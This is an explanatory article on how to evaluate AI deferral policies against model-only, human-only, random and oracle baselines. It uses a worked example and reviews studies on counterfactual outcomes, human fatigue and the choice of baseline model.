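# Baselines for evaluating when an AI should defer to a human

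## What a deferral study measures

In machine learning, deferral means that an AI model handles some cases itself and passes the others to a human. A deferral policy is the rule that decides which cases to pass. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples: an online platform that used to moderate hate speech automatically and now sends a small share of cases to people, and a hospital where doctors used to diagnose every patient and a model now diagnoses some of them. The question of when to defer also arises for AI agents that can stop partway through a task and ask a human.

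Researchers evaluate a deferral policy by running it on a set of cases, scoring the results, and comparing the score with that of a simpler arrangement, called a baseline. Most of the difficulty is in the comparison, because the same policy can look excellent against one baseline and pointless against another on the same data, and both comparisons can be sound.

### Cases, rewards and the value of a policy

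A case x is all the information available to the policy when it decides, such as a post, a retinal scan, or a request to an agent. The model's expected reward, m(x), is the average score it would get if it could attempt that case many times. The human's expected reward, h(x), is the same average for the human. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, expected reward is the probability of being right, so m(x) = 0.60 means the model would be right six times in ten on average. A test set normally contains only the realised reward from a single attempt at each case (here a 0 or a 1), so researchers have to estimate m(x) and h(x).

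The human may well see more than x. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who has cared for a patient for years and knows things that aren't in any record available to the model. For that doctor, h(x) is an average over everything the doctor can see and the policy can't. An easy patient and a hard one may have the same x.

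Passing a case to the human also has a cost in time, money or delay, which the deferral cost c expresses in units of reward. For example, c = 0.05 means that one handover loses as much reward as a drop of five percentage points in the chance of success on that case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) allows the cost to vary from case to case, but a single number is enough here. The deferral rate is the share of cases that go to the human, and coverage is the share the model keeps.

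Now let d(x) be 1 if the policy defers case x and 0 if the model keeps it. Over n cases, the value of the policy is

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-d(x_i))\,m(x_i) + d(x_i)\,\big(h(x_i)-c\big)\Big].$$

Each kept case contributes m(x), each deferred case contributes h(x) − c, and V is the average over all of them together.

Papers in this field usually minimise a loss, whereas this formula uses a reward, but the terms are combined in the same way. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) adds the model's loss on the cases it keeps, the expert's loss on the cases the model passes on, and c times the deferral rate. If loss is 1 minus reward, this total is 1 minus V. The papers' notation is easy to misread, because Soen and colleagues write h for the model, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how to measure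 and use uncertainty in language-model agents, uses m(x) for the expert's prediction.

The formula assumes that cases are separate, which is reasonable for scans and posts but less so for agents. If an agent deletes a file at step 3, that changes what a human can still rescue at step 10. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that the reward a human can recover is greatest before the agent takes an irreversible action, and may shrink afterwards. A study of agents therefore has to specify whether a case is a whole task or a single step, because otherwise m(x) and h(x) are not well defined.

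An invented example will make the later comparisons concrete. There are five kinds of case, all equally common, and c = 0.05.

| Kind of case | Model's expected reward, m(x) | Human's expected reward, h(x) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The model's reward is 0.60 on both C and D, so its reward alone can't distinguish them. The human does worse than the model on C and far better on D. On E, the human does even worse than the model, although the model fails most often there and people would intuitively defer that kind of case first. On B, the model does well by ordinary standards, but the human does better.

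### From rejection to deferral

Researchers first studied a narrower problem, in which a model may decline to answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) points to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. A model with a reject option returns either a prediction or a symbol meaning "no answer". Its designers want it to be accurate on the cases it answers and to answer as many cases as possible (high coverage). These goals conflict because a model can raise its accuracy by answering only where it is most confident.

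Chow's rule gives the best policy for this trade-off. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a fixed penalty λ, less than one half, the model should decline whenever the probability of the most likely answer is below 1 − λ. At λ = 0.3, for instance, the model answers only if it is at least 70% likely to be right. The threshold depends only on the penalties, not on who handles the case afterwards, so a rule like this cannot treat C and D differently.

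Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that after a "pass", somebody often still has to decide the case, and that person is better at some cases than at others. They imagine a melanoma detector that is poor at spotting non-pigmented melanomas and so passes possible ones to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the detector should have answered despite being unsure (E in the table). They called their alternative "learning to defer".

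A rejection objective assigns the same penalty to every case the model passes on, while a deferral objective assigns the loss that the next decision-maker actually incurs on that case. If that loss is constant, the two objectives coincide, as Madras and colleagues proved. Mozannar and Sontag also obtain rejection as a special case of their objective by making the expert's cost constant. Under a deferral objective, the policy should defer where the human is expected to do better than the model by more than the deferral cost, which need not be where the model is least certain.

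Madras and colleagues tested the idea on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict who will reoffend. Because real human decisions were hard to obtain, they simulated the human with a second classifier that also knew whether the defendant had reoffended violently. In one version, they made the simulated human unreliable on younger defendants by flipping its predictions for that group with 30% probability, which left it less accurate overall than the model. The policy that learned to defer did so more often on older defendants and less often on younger ones. It beat the rejection policy at each deferral rate, and its best versions beat both the model and the simulated human alone.

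That demonstrates the mechanism clearly, but under rather favorable conditions. The researchers put the human's weakness in a group defined by age, and age was among the model's inputs, so the policy could detect the weakness. Real people's weaknesses may not correspond to any information available to the policy.

Rejection is still useful when the human is about equally good at everything. In that case only the model's reliability varies, so a policy loses little by considering it alone. Some current work focuses on learning that reliability. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models backed by human experts who can become overloaded, and uses the experts' feedback during deployment to estimate how accurate a fixed language model is.

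### Why one score is not enough

Suppose a team of model and human gets 88% of its cases right. The model might be very good. The human might be very good, and the policy might defer a lot. Or both might be mediocre overall but good at different things, with a policy that sorts the cases well. Only the last of these is to the policy's credit. Rearranging the value formula separates the parts somewhat:

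$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m(x_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{deferred } i}\big[h(x_i)-c-m(x_i)\big].$$

The first term is the model's average reward, which the policy does not affect. The second term adds up the gain or loss from each deferral. It can be large because the policy chooses cases carefully, or because the human outperforms the model on nearly all of them, so that even a careless policy scores well.

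A high deferral rate can be enough to show that a system's low error is mostly the experts' low error. In a housing-dataset experiment in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), the system deferred 91% of cases with one expert available, 93% with two, and 99% with three. The paper also reports the expert's own error and the error from random deferral at the same rate, and its method has a lower error than both.

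Palomba and colleagues criticize recent papers for judging a deferring system by the team's final accuracy. They compare this to a drug trial, where researchers must show that the drug caused any improvement in patients. Their two examples call for different comparisons. The platform used to rely on the model, so its managers will ask what the human moderators added. The hospital used to rely on doctors, so it will ask what the model added. The same team accuracy could be an improvement for the platform but a decline for the hospital.

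A medical study shows how much reference points help in interpreting a result, and also how they can mislead. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) examined the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors detect from photographs of the back of the eye. The error rate was roughly 5.5% when doctors graded the images, 4% when an algorithm graded all of them, and roughly 3.5% when the images were divided between the algorithm and doctors. The 3.5% would mean little without the other two figures. Compared with them, it suggests that choosing which cases to give to doctors reduced errors. This is partly true, because the algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images and far more than its average on a small remainder, which could go to doctors.

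But Raghu and colleagues state that the gain has another source. Automating some of the images frees doctors' time, and their calculation reassigns that time to the remaining images, so more doctors look at each one. The doctors therefore worked under better conditions for the 3.5% result than for the 5.5% result, which raised h(x) in the notation above. This is a real benefit for a hospital, but treating h(x) as fixed would attribute all of it to the policy's choice of cases.

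A study needs baselines that each remove one contributor to the score. The model-only baseline removes the human by never deferring. The human-only baseline removes the model by always deferring, so c is subtracted from its score on every case. Whichever of the two scores higher is the better single source, and Nalisnick and colleagues use the word complementarity for a team that does better than either member could alone. Random deferral keeps both the model and the human but removes the choice of cases, because it defers each case with the same fixed probability, whatever the case contains. The best-threshold rejection oracle removes the human from the choice of cases but still has the human do the deferred work. It uses the model's true expected reward on every case, which no real system has, and defers when that reward falls below a threshold. Its score is taken at whichever threshold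 turns out best.

These baselines test different things, so a margin over one doesn't imply a margin over another. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) studied a small, fast model playing the video game Doom that can pass decisions to a slower reasoning model. (No human is involved, but the arithmetic is the same.) Passing on the decisions where the fast model was least confident gave an accuracy 0.13 higher than passing on the same share at random, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.18. That is good evidence that the fast model's confidence helps identify which decisions to pass on. It doesn't show whether the pair also beats the reasoning model working alone, which correctly answered 69% of the questions about what to do next.

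## Collecting outcomes for both the model and the human

Scoring the human-only baseline requires the human's result on every case, including those the policy left with the model. The model-only baseline likewise requires the model's results on the cases that went to the human. A working system normally produces only one of these results for each case. The other is a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened if the other party had taken the case. Researchers can have both the human and the model answer every case, simulate the human, or estimate the missing results from the system's log. Their choice limits which baselines they can compute.

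### Both parties answer every case

If the model and the human each attempt every case, the researcher can work out afterwards what any policy would have scored, including model-only, human-only, random deferral and deferral at each threshold. The human has to do all the work that deferral was supposed to save, so researchers often reuse datasets that people have already labelled. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ones: Galaxy Zoo, with 30 human answers for each galaxy image, and a hate-speech dataset, with 3 for each tweet.

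In both datasets, the "true" label is the majority vote of the people who labelled the item, which constrains h(x). Galaxy Zoo's question has two possible answers (smooth or not smooth), so at least half the labellers count as right about every image, even when most of them are wrong about the galaxy. The dataset therefore can't include items like kind E in the running example, where the human succeeds one time in five. An evaluation on such data misses the cases where deferring does the most harm.

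### Simulated humans

A simulated human is usually a program that gives wrong answers at a rate the researcher sets. It answers every case for free, and the researcher knows h(x) exactly. But any benefit from deferral depends on the error rates the researcher chose. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) notes that the system rarely defers if the synthetic experts are too weak, and that the model becomes redundant if they are nearly perfect. A gain with experts tuned to fall between these extremes shows that a method can find complementarity when it exists, but not how much of it real people would provide.

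Simulations also often ignore the case itself. In one experiment in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), the simulated annotator's chance of being right depends on how far into a session it is, not on the image. At any given moment, a rejection policy is therefore enough, and a policy gains nothing in the simulation by telling C from D.

Mou and colleagues checked this simplification by replaying 200 real answers from each of three annotators. Their method, which tracks the expert's reliability over time, beat ordinary learning to defer by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points with simulated annotators, and by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points with the real answers. That's fairly reassuring, although 200 answers were too few to distinguish the smallest gain from zero.

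Some researchers use language models to simulate the human. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people and concluded that it did not simulate their behavior accurately. A model newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, might do better, but the usual tests would not show that it was good enough for this purpose. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), one common check is whether the simulation reproduces the direction or statistical significance of effects seen in people. A simulator could pass that check and still be wrong about which individual cases people find hard, which is what h(x) measures.

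### When the log holds one outcome per case

Suppose a live policy defers B and D and keeps A, C and E. The human's average reward in the log is 0.925, based only on B and D. A researcher who subtracts the deferral cost and uses the result as the human-only baseline gets 0.875. The true baseline is 0.64, because the human would have done badly on C and E. The policy scores 0.72, so it beats the human by 0.08, but the mistaken baseline makes it appear to lose by 0.155.

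Palomba and colleagues set out what such logs can support in two scenarios, and in both of them human answers exist only for the deferred cases. In the more favorable scenario, the researcher can still run the model on every case, for example in an internal test where running it is cheap and has no side effects. Each of the n₁ deferred cases then has a realised reward for both parties, and the average effect of deferring them is

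$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{deferred } i}\big[r_i^{\text{human}} - r_i^{\text{model}}\big].$$

In the example, this is (0.15 + 0.30)/2 = 0.225 before the deferral cost. Team accuracy minus model accuracy, the more familiar comparison, is only 0.09 because it averages the same gain over all cases, including the three-fifths where nothing changed. The effect can also be computed by group. On a chest X-ray dataset at 80% coverage, Palomba and colleagues found that deferral raised accuracy by about 0.26 on the deferred male patients, but the effect for female patients was smaller and not statistically significant.

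In this scenario, the researcher can compute the model-only baseline exactly and can score any policy that defers only cases with a human answer in the log. The researcher can't score human-only or random deferral without further assumptions, because both defer some cases that have no human answer in the log.

In the harder scenario, the model's answers are also missing for the deferred cases, perhaps because running the model is costly or has side effects. No case has both outcomes. Here Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity, a method from economics and medicine. The policy gives each case a score k and defers those above a threshold κ. Cases just above and just below κ should be nearly alike, yet the human handled the former and the model the latter, so the jump in average reward at the threshold estimates how much better the human does there:

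$$\tau_{\text{RD}} = \lim_{k \downarrow \kappa} E[r \mid k] - \lim_{k \uparrow \kappa} E[r \mid k].$$

If the jump is larger than c, deferring slightly more should help. On synthetic data, the jump behaved as it should. It was about −0.36 at 20% coverage and +0.49 at 60%, and was not distinguishable from zero between 40% and 50%, where team accuracy peaked. On the real datasets, most estimates were not distinguishable from zero, partly because the test sets were small. The method also gives no information about cases far from the threshold, so it can't supply either single-source baseline. It also assumes that human accuracy changes smoothly around the threshold, which is false if people try harder on deferred cases.

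You can learn much more from a log if the policy assigns cases partly at random. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe and Gangrade, 2023) shows that when a model declines to answer partly at random, we can estimate how it would have scored if it had answered every case. The same method works for the human. Suppose the policy defers B and D with probability 0.9 and the other kinds with probability 0.1. The human's raw average in the log is about 0.87, but dividing each reward by the probability of deferral, then averaging over all cases, recovers the correct 0.69 before cost. Palomba and colleagues object that nobody assigns patients to a doctor at random. The objection is weaker near the threshold, where it is unclear whether the model or the human would do better, but randomising only there again gives only local information.

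### When the reward depends on the action taken

A researcher can score any answer to a scan with a known diagnosis, but many decisions have no such label. *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of rearrest, which can be observed only if a prisoner is released. Saving the model's recommendation for every such case is not enough to score the model, because the reward for a recommendation is missing whenever the human did something else.

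Gao and colleagues correct for this by weighting outcomes. If doctors give a treatment to one in four patients of a certain type, each treated patient of that type counts four times. The correction is valid only if nothing outside the recorded data influenced both the choice and the outcome, so the researchers explicitly assume that the experts have no private information. That assumption is awkward for deferral, because private information, such as what a doctor has learned about a patient over the years, is a major reason to ask a human.

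Randomising whether the human sees the algorithm's recommendation can avoid the assumption. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 1,900 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random subset of cases. Nobody can observe what an arrestee who received cash bail would have done if released without it, so the judge's error rate is unknown with or without the algorithm. The difference between the two rates can still be estimated, because the two groups of arrestees are alike on average and the unknown share who would have offended after release cancels out. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The experiment never let the algorithm decide alone, so it gives only upper and lower bounds on the difference between the algorithm's error rate and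 the judge's.

### Recorded answers and live deferral

Even a complete set of recorded human answers can mislead, because people may answer differently once they are part of a deferral system. Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. They recruited 198 people online, who each judged whether an animal was present in 80 images that a model had deferred. Each image came with one of four messages: no information about the model's output, a notice that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both. Each participant saw 20 images with each message, assigned at random. The researchers chose the images so that the model was right on half of them.

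Participants who saw neither the deferral notice nor the model's prediction were right 58.4% of the time. The deferral notice alone raised this to 61.9%. The researchers suspect that people inferred the images were hard and concentrated more, but they did not test this. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over the conditions with and without the notice. Most of the drop came from images the model had got wrong. Participants who saw only the prediction were right on 41.9% of these, compared with 50.6% under the other messages.

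The notice therefore raised h(x) by 3.5 points with no change to the policy or the images. Bondi and colleagues' system deferred 1% of images, so this would barely change the team's score, but if it deferred 40%, the gain would be 1.4 points. They don't expect the same pattern on every dataset. Two wildlife experts who took the test also did better with the notice, though they responded to the messages somewhat differently from the volunteers.

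The human's expected reward on one case also depends on which other cases the policy defers, and answers recorded on an ordinary mix of cases don't capture that. Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people classify 150 galaxy images each, drawn from the same pools in different proportions. Participants classified smooth galaxies correctly 62% of the time when 90% of their images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when only 10% were (the last two figures did not differ significantly). Further analysis suggested that long runs of the same answer made people doubt their judgement and switch to a wrong one. Deferral policies can easily produce such runs. On a chest X-ray dataset whose rarer class made up 3% of the training images, three policies deferred between 38% and 48% of that class at 90% coverage.

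### Fatigue and the deferral rate

Workload has a similar effect. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulate a human whose accuracy w depends on ρ, the number of cases they have already handled in a session:

$$w(\rho)=\begin{cases} w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\,(\rho/\rho_1)^2 & \text{if } \rho\le\rho_1\\[4pt] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(\rho-\rho_2)}} & \text{if } \rho>\rho_1.\end{cases}$$

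Accuracy rises from w₀ to its peak over the first ρ₁ cases, then falls towards w_base, most steeply around ρ₂. The parameter k controls how sharp the fall is. In the harshest setting, accuracy drops from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps. In that setting, a policy trained to take workload into account averaged 72.4% accuracy across all coverage levels, compared with 67.4% for the best of four other methods.

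Fatigue affects the baselines more than that margin suggests. The deferral methods beat both the model alone and the human alone at intermediate coverage when the human tired at a normal or rapid rate, but showed no advantage over either when the human hardly tired. The human in the human-only baseline is the most tired because they handle every case, while a policy that defers fewer cases gets a fresher human. If handling every case in the running example lowered the human's accuracy by 0.10, the human-only score would fall from 0.64 to 0.54, and the policy that defers B and D would win by 0.18 instead of 0.08. The extra 0.10 would come from resting the human rather than from choosing cases better, much as freeing doctors' time produced a gain in the retinopathy study.

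Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they used simulated humans and assumed that every case is equally tiring. Evidence from real people is mixed. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They also identified nine image annotators whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the halves of a session, though this doesn't show how common such declines are. Pesenti and colleagues saw no decline over 150 galaxies. A study should therefore measure h at the workload the policy would create and the human-only baseline at full workload.

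### One person or a committee, and how many attempts

"The human" can mean one person or a vote among several, and which baseline is stronger can depend on which is used. In the Serengeti data, a single volunteer had an accuracy of 0.961, the model 0.972, and the volunteers' consensus 1.0, but the consensus is perfect only because it is also the ground truth. In a separate check that Bondi and colleagues cite, experts and volunteers agreed on 96% of images.

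The baseline should use whoever would receive the deferred cases and count their full cost. Suppose three people decide a question with two answers by majority vote, their errors are independent, and each person costs 0.05. On D, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.90 with one person to 0.97 with three, but this gain is smaller than the extra 0.10 in cost. On E, the chance falls from 0.20 to 0.10, because a majority vote among people who are usually wrong is wrong even more often.

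One attempt at each case is enough to estimate an average over thousands of cases, since the noise largely cancels. But rules that compare m(x) with h(x) case by case need the expected reward for each case, and one realised reward is a poor substitute. Researchers can rerun a language model, but a precise estimate takes many runs. At m(x) = 0.60, the standard error is 0.15 after ten independent attempts and 0.05 after a hundred, while the gap between model and human on C is only 0.10. If a model always gives the same answer, researchers have to average its rewards over similar cases instead.

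Researchers usually collect answers from different people, because someone asked twice remembers their earlier answer. This estimates the average person's reward, not the reward of the particular person on duty. If h(x) is 0.80, the 3 answers per tweet in the hate-speech data give a standard error of 0.23, and Galaxy Zoo's 30 give 0.07. These figures hold only if raters are interchangeable. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that modelling raters' behavior across items raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

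### What to record for each case

- The information the policy had, its score for the case, the threshold, and the probability of deferral if chance played a part.
- Who acted, and the model's answer even when the human acted, with the result of every repeated attempt.
- Each person's own answer, with an anonymous identifier, as well as any committee vote.
- What the human saw, including any deferral notice or model prediction.
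- How many cases that person had already handled in the session, and how long this one took.
- The outcome, who or what determined it, and when it arrived. In a system with a queue, the label for a deferred case comes only after an expert reaches it, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* points out, so an outcome that is still missing needs its own code and not a zero.

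## The model alone and the human alone

With a result for both parties on every case, model-only and human-only are plain averages, with c subtracted from the human's. In the running example:

$$V_{\text{model}} = \frac{0.95+0.80+0.60+0.60+0.30}{5} = 0.65$$

$$V_{\text{human}} = \frac{0.90+0.95+0.50+0.90+0.20}{5} - 0.05 = 0.69 - 0.05 = 0.64$$

Without a deferral cost, the human alone does better than the model alone. The two baselines are equal at c = 0.04, and the model does better at c = 0.05.

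Comparing a policy with the model alone shows whether adding the human and the deferral rule improved the score. After the deduction for the human's time, the policy that defers B and D scores 0.72, which is 0.07 per case more than the model alone.

### A weak model is easy to beat

Suppose the model were worse by 0.20 on every kind of case, so that model-only scored 0.45. A policy that deferred everything except D would keep the worst possible kind, because D is where the human's advantage is largest. It would still score 0.55 and beat model-only by 0.10, but only because it hands four-fifths of the work to somebody better. The human-only baseline makes the problem clear, because deferring every case would score 0.64.

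Training can accidentally produce a model that defers every case to experts. This happened with one existing training method in an experiment in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026). The system's accuracy of about 70.3% came entirely from the experts, and the model had not learned to classify at all.

In the opposite case, a strong model raises a weak human's performance. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from experiments in which people worked with generative AI. The combinations beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average. Only 171 of the comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those the combinations fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever of the two did better alone. For the rest, more than nine-tenths of the total, nobody can tell whether the AI would have done better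 alone. These experiments cover many kinds of joint work besides deferral, and the ones that measured the AI alone may be unusual.

### The better single source

The bar for a real joint gain is therefore the better single source, max(V_model, V_human). In the running example it is 0.65, and the policy clears it by 0.07. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property of a team on a given dataset. The size of the margin is worth reporting too, partly because it depends so much on c:

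| Deferral cost, c | Better single source | Policy that defers B and D | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 (human) | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 0.04 | 0.65 (level) | 0.724 | 0.074 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 (model) | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 (model) | 0.70 | 0.05 |

For any policy that defers some cases and keeps others, the margin over the better baseline is largest at the value of c where the two baselines perform equally well. Below that value, raising c hurts human-only more than it hurts the policy, so the margin grows. Above it, the margin shrinks because raising c hurts the policy but doesn't affect model-only. A researcher who can choose c can therefore pick the value that makes the team look best.

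Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, give results at five costs, which makes the effect visible in real data. They used the Focus dataset, in which five crowd workers had labelled text from biomedical journals. A correct label earned a reward of 1, and each test set had 300 cases. The algorithm learned from simulated records of past decisions, which showed the reward only for the label the worker had chosen. The researchers' joint method trains the algorithm and the deferral rule together. These are total rewards, averaged over five random splits of the data:

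| Deferral cost | Human-only | Algorithm-only | Joint method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 ± 4.2 | 231.2 ± 2.0 | 250.3 ± 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 235.3 ± 4.2 | 231.2 ± 2.0 | 237.5 ± 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 220.3 ± 4.2 | 231.2 ± 2.0 | 239.7 ± 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 160.3 ± 4.2 | 231.2 ± 2.0 | 230.3 ± 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 100.3 ± 4.2 | 231.2 ± 2.0 | 231.2 ± 1.9 |

At zero cost, the joint method beats the algorithm by 19 but does no better than the human alone. At a cost of 0.5, it only uses the algorithm. Gao and colleagues chose a cost of 0.05 for their main result because complementarity appears there. The joint method has the highest average at that cost, but only its lead of 6.3 over the algorithm is statistically significant, not its lead of 2.2 over the human. The evidence is better at a cost of 0.1, where the joint method beats both baselines by a statistically significant margin and leads the better one by 8.5, or about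 0.03 per case.

The joint method's reward rises when the cost goes from 0.05 to 0.1, which is odd because a higher cost can't help any fixed policy. The policies it learned at 0.1 would have scored at least 239.7 at 0.05, so training at 0.05 missed at least 2.2 of available reward, which is as large as the joint method's lead over the human at that cost.

When the two baselines are close, the higher one may be higher by chance, so it is safer to test the policy against each and claim a joint gain only if it beats both.

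### Whose performance is "the human alone"?

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared a team of a person and a language model with each working alone. All three received a standard inventory algorithm's recommendations. The team scored 0.5338, against 0.4842 for the better of the two working alone, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0001). Giving the baselines the algorithm too was a good decision, because otherwise some of the gain might have come from the algorithm. But the human baseline is an average over participants, so it can hide people who would do better alone.

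In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) had 800 people assign patients to appointment slots in a fictional hospital. Each task had 20 patients. An algorithm made the assignments it was most confident about and left the rest, between 5 and 20 patients, to the participant. Across all participants, results were best when the algorithm assigned 2 patients and the human 18, and this beat either working alone. However, the strongest 40% of participants did better assigning all 20 patients themselves than under the combined policy. The middle fifth did best when the algorithm left them 15 patients.

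Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues deliberately gave the algorithm less accurate information than the participants had, so the size of the gain reflects their design. They also ranked participants by their scores in the same experiment, so some of the top group were probably lucky. Luck affects scores more when a person makes all 20 assignments, so the human-only result for that group may be slightly too high. Even so, a hospital with unusually able staff shouldn't measure a system against average staff.

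For the Focus data, Gao and colleagues also built a version that chooses which of the five workers receives each deferred case. At zero cost it earned 270.4, compared with 250.3 for the human-only baseline. But that baseline picks a worker at random, and the workers' accuracies ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The most accurate worker would have earned about 279 by labelling all 300 cases, more than either. When one person can take all the work, the human-only baseline should be the most accurate person.

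### Which model counts as "the model alone"?

Two models can usually serve as the model-only baseline: the one inside the deferral system, with deferral switched off, and the best one the researchers could have trained to work by itself. Their performance can differ a lot, because training a model to work with a human may make it worse alone.

Sometimes this is intentional. A model with limited capacity can give up accuracy on cases the human handles well and spend it on cases the human gets wrong. Sometimes it is a side effect of the training method, as Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, explain. Common methods treat "pass this to expert j" as an extra answer beside the ordinary ones, and reward that answer whenever the expert is right. The ordinary answers then have to share probability with the experts. If η_y(x) is the true probability of answer y, and A(x) is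 the sum of the experts' accuracies on the case, the model learns to give y the probability

$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \frac{\eta_y(x)}{1 + A(x)}.$$

If two answers have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and there are three experts with accuracy 0.75, the learned probabilities are about 0.25 and 0.06. The gap between them shrinks from 0.60 to 0.18, so the model confuses the two answers more easily. With a single expert, a non-zero deferral cost can cause a similar problem. When Liu and colleagues tested a standard method on dog breeds, the system's error rose from 42.7% with 4 simulated experts to 48.0% with 20, and the model's own accuracy also fell. An ideal system would never get worse with more experts. If a study uses only its own weakened model as the baseline, deferral looks more valuable.

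*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) avoids the problem by comparing models trained to defer, when they deferred no cases, with models trained in other ways. On images of eyes with glaucoma, the two models trained to defer were right 64.3% and 44.2% of the time, while the best of the other models was right 70.5% of the time.

*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) shows most clearly how far the choice of model can change a conclusion. In its experiment, an AI gives advice and a human makes the final decision on how to classify photographs of everyday objects and dog breeds. This is not deferral, but the baselines work the same way. Amin, Yin and Khanna trained one specialist model to agree with people where people are confident, and another to be right where people are unsure. An ensemble then shows the human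 the advice of whichever specialist is more confident. The humans were simulated from real people's answers and scored 65.1% alone.

| AI | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Specialist in agreeing with people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Specialist in people's weak spots | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Ensemble of the two specialists | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The model that specializes in weak spots is the worst of the models when working alone, yet its team with the human beats the human alone by almost 5 points. That team clearly outperforms both of its members, but it beats the standard model alone by only 0.1 points, which is well within the margin of error.

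The ensemble's team is the best of the four and beats the standard model alone by about 5 points, even though both specialists are weaker than the standard model. But the ensemble can also work alone, and it then scores 82.6%, which is 7.5 points higher than its team with the human. Amin and colleagues also stopped training early, at roughly human accuracy, to leave room for a human contribution, so a fully trained standard model would presumably have been a stronger baseline.

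A study should report both model-only baselines: the system's own model with deferral switched off, which shows what deferral adds to that model, and the best standalone model, which shows whether the whole system was worth building. Gao and colleagues report only a model trained to work alone, so their joint method's lead over it combines the effect of deferral with the effect of training the model differently. Their two-stage method helps separate these effects because it adds a deferral rule to that same standalone model. At a cost of 0.05, it earned 231.3, compared with 231.2 without deferral.

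### When a policy ties with model-only

A policy's lead over model-only is its deferral rate times the average net gain per deferred case, or 0.40 × 0.175 = 0.07 for the policy that defers B and D. The lead can be near zero either because the policy rarely defers or because its deferrals gain little on average.

A policy that rarely defers will score about the same as the model-only baseline, however well or badly it chooses which cases to defer. At a 1% deferral rate, it would gain only 0.01 before subtracting the cost of deferral, even if every deferral corrected a wrong answer. In a test set of 1,000 cases, only the ten deferred cases would provide information about its choices. Researchers should reuse the model's recorded answers for the other 990, because running a language model again would add random differences larger than the effect.

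A policy can also defer often and only tie with the model alone, because its good and bad deferrals cancel. In the running example, deferring A and B scores exactly 0.65. After subtracting the deferral cost c, using the human gains 0.10 on B and loses 0.10 on A, so 40% of the cases go to a person for no net benefit. The raw success rate rises from 0.65 to 0.67, so the policy ties only if the study subtracts c.

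A tie with the better of the two baselines may be the best result a policy can achieve. If the human doesn't beat the model by more than c on any input, the right policy never defers, as with the Focus data when c is 0.5. A policy that can choose never to defer or always to defer should at least match the better baseline. If it does clearly worse, something went wrong in training it or in setting its threshold.

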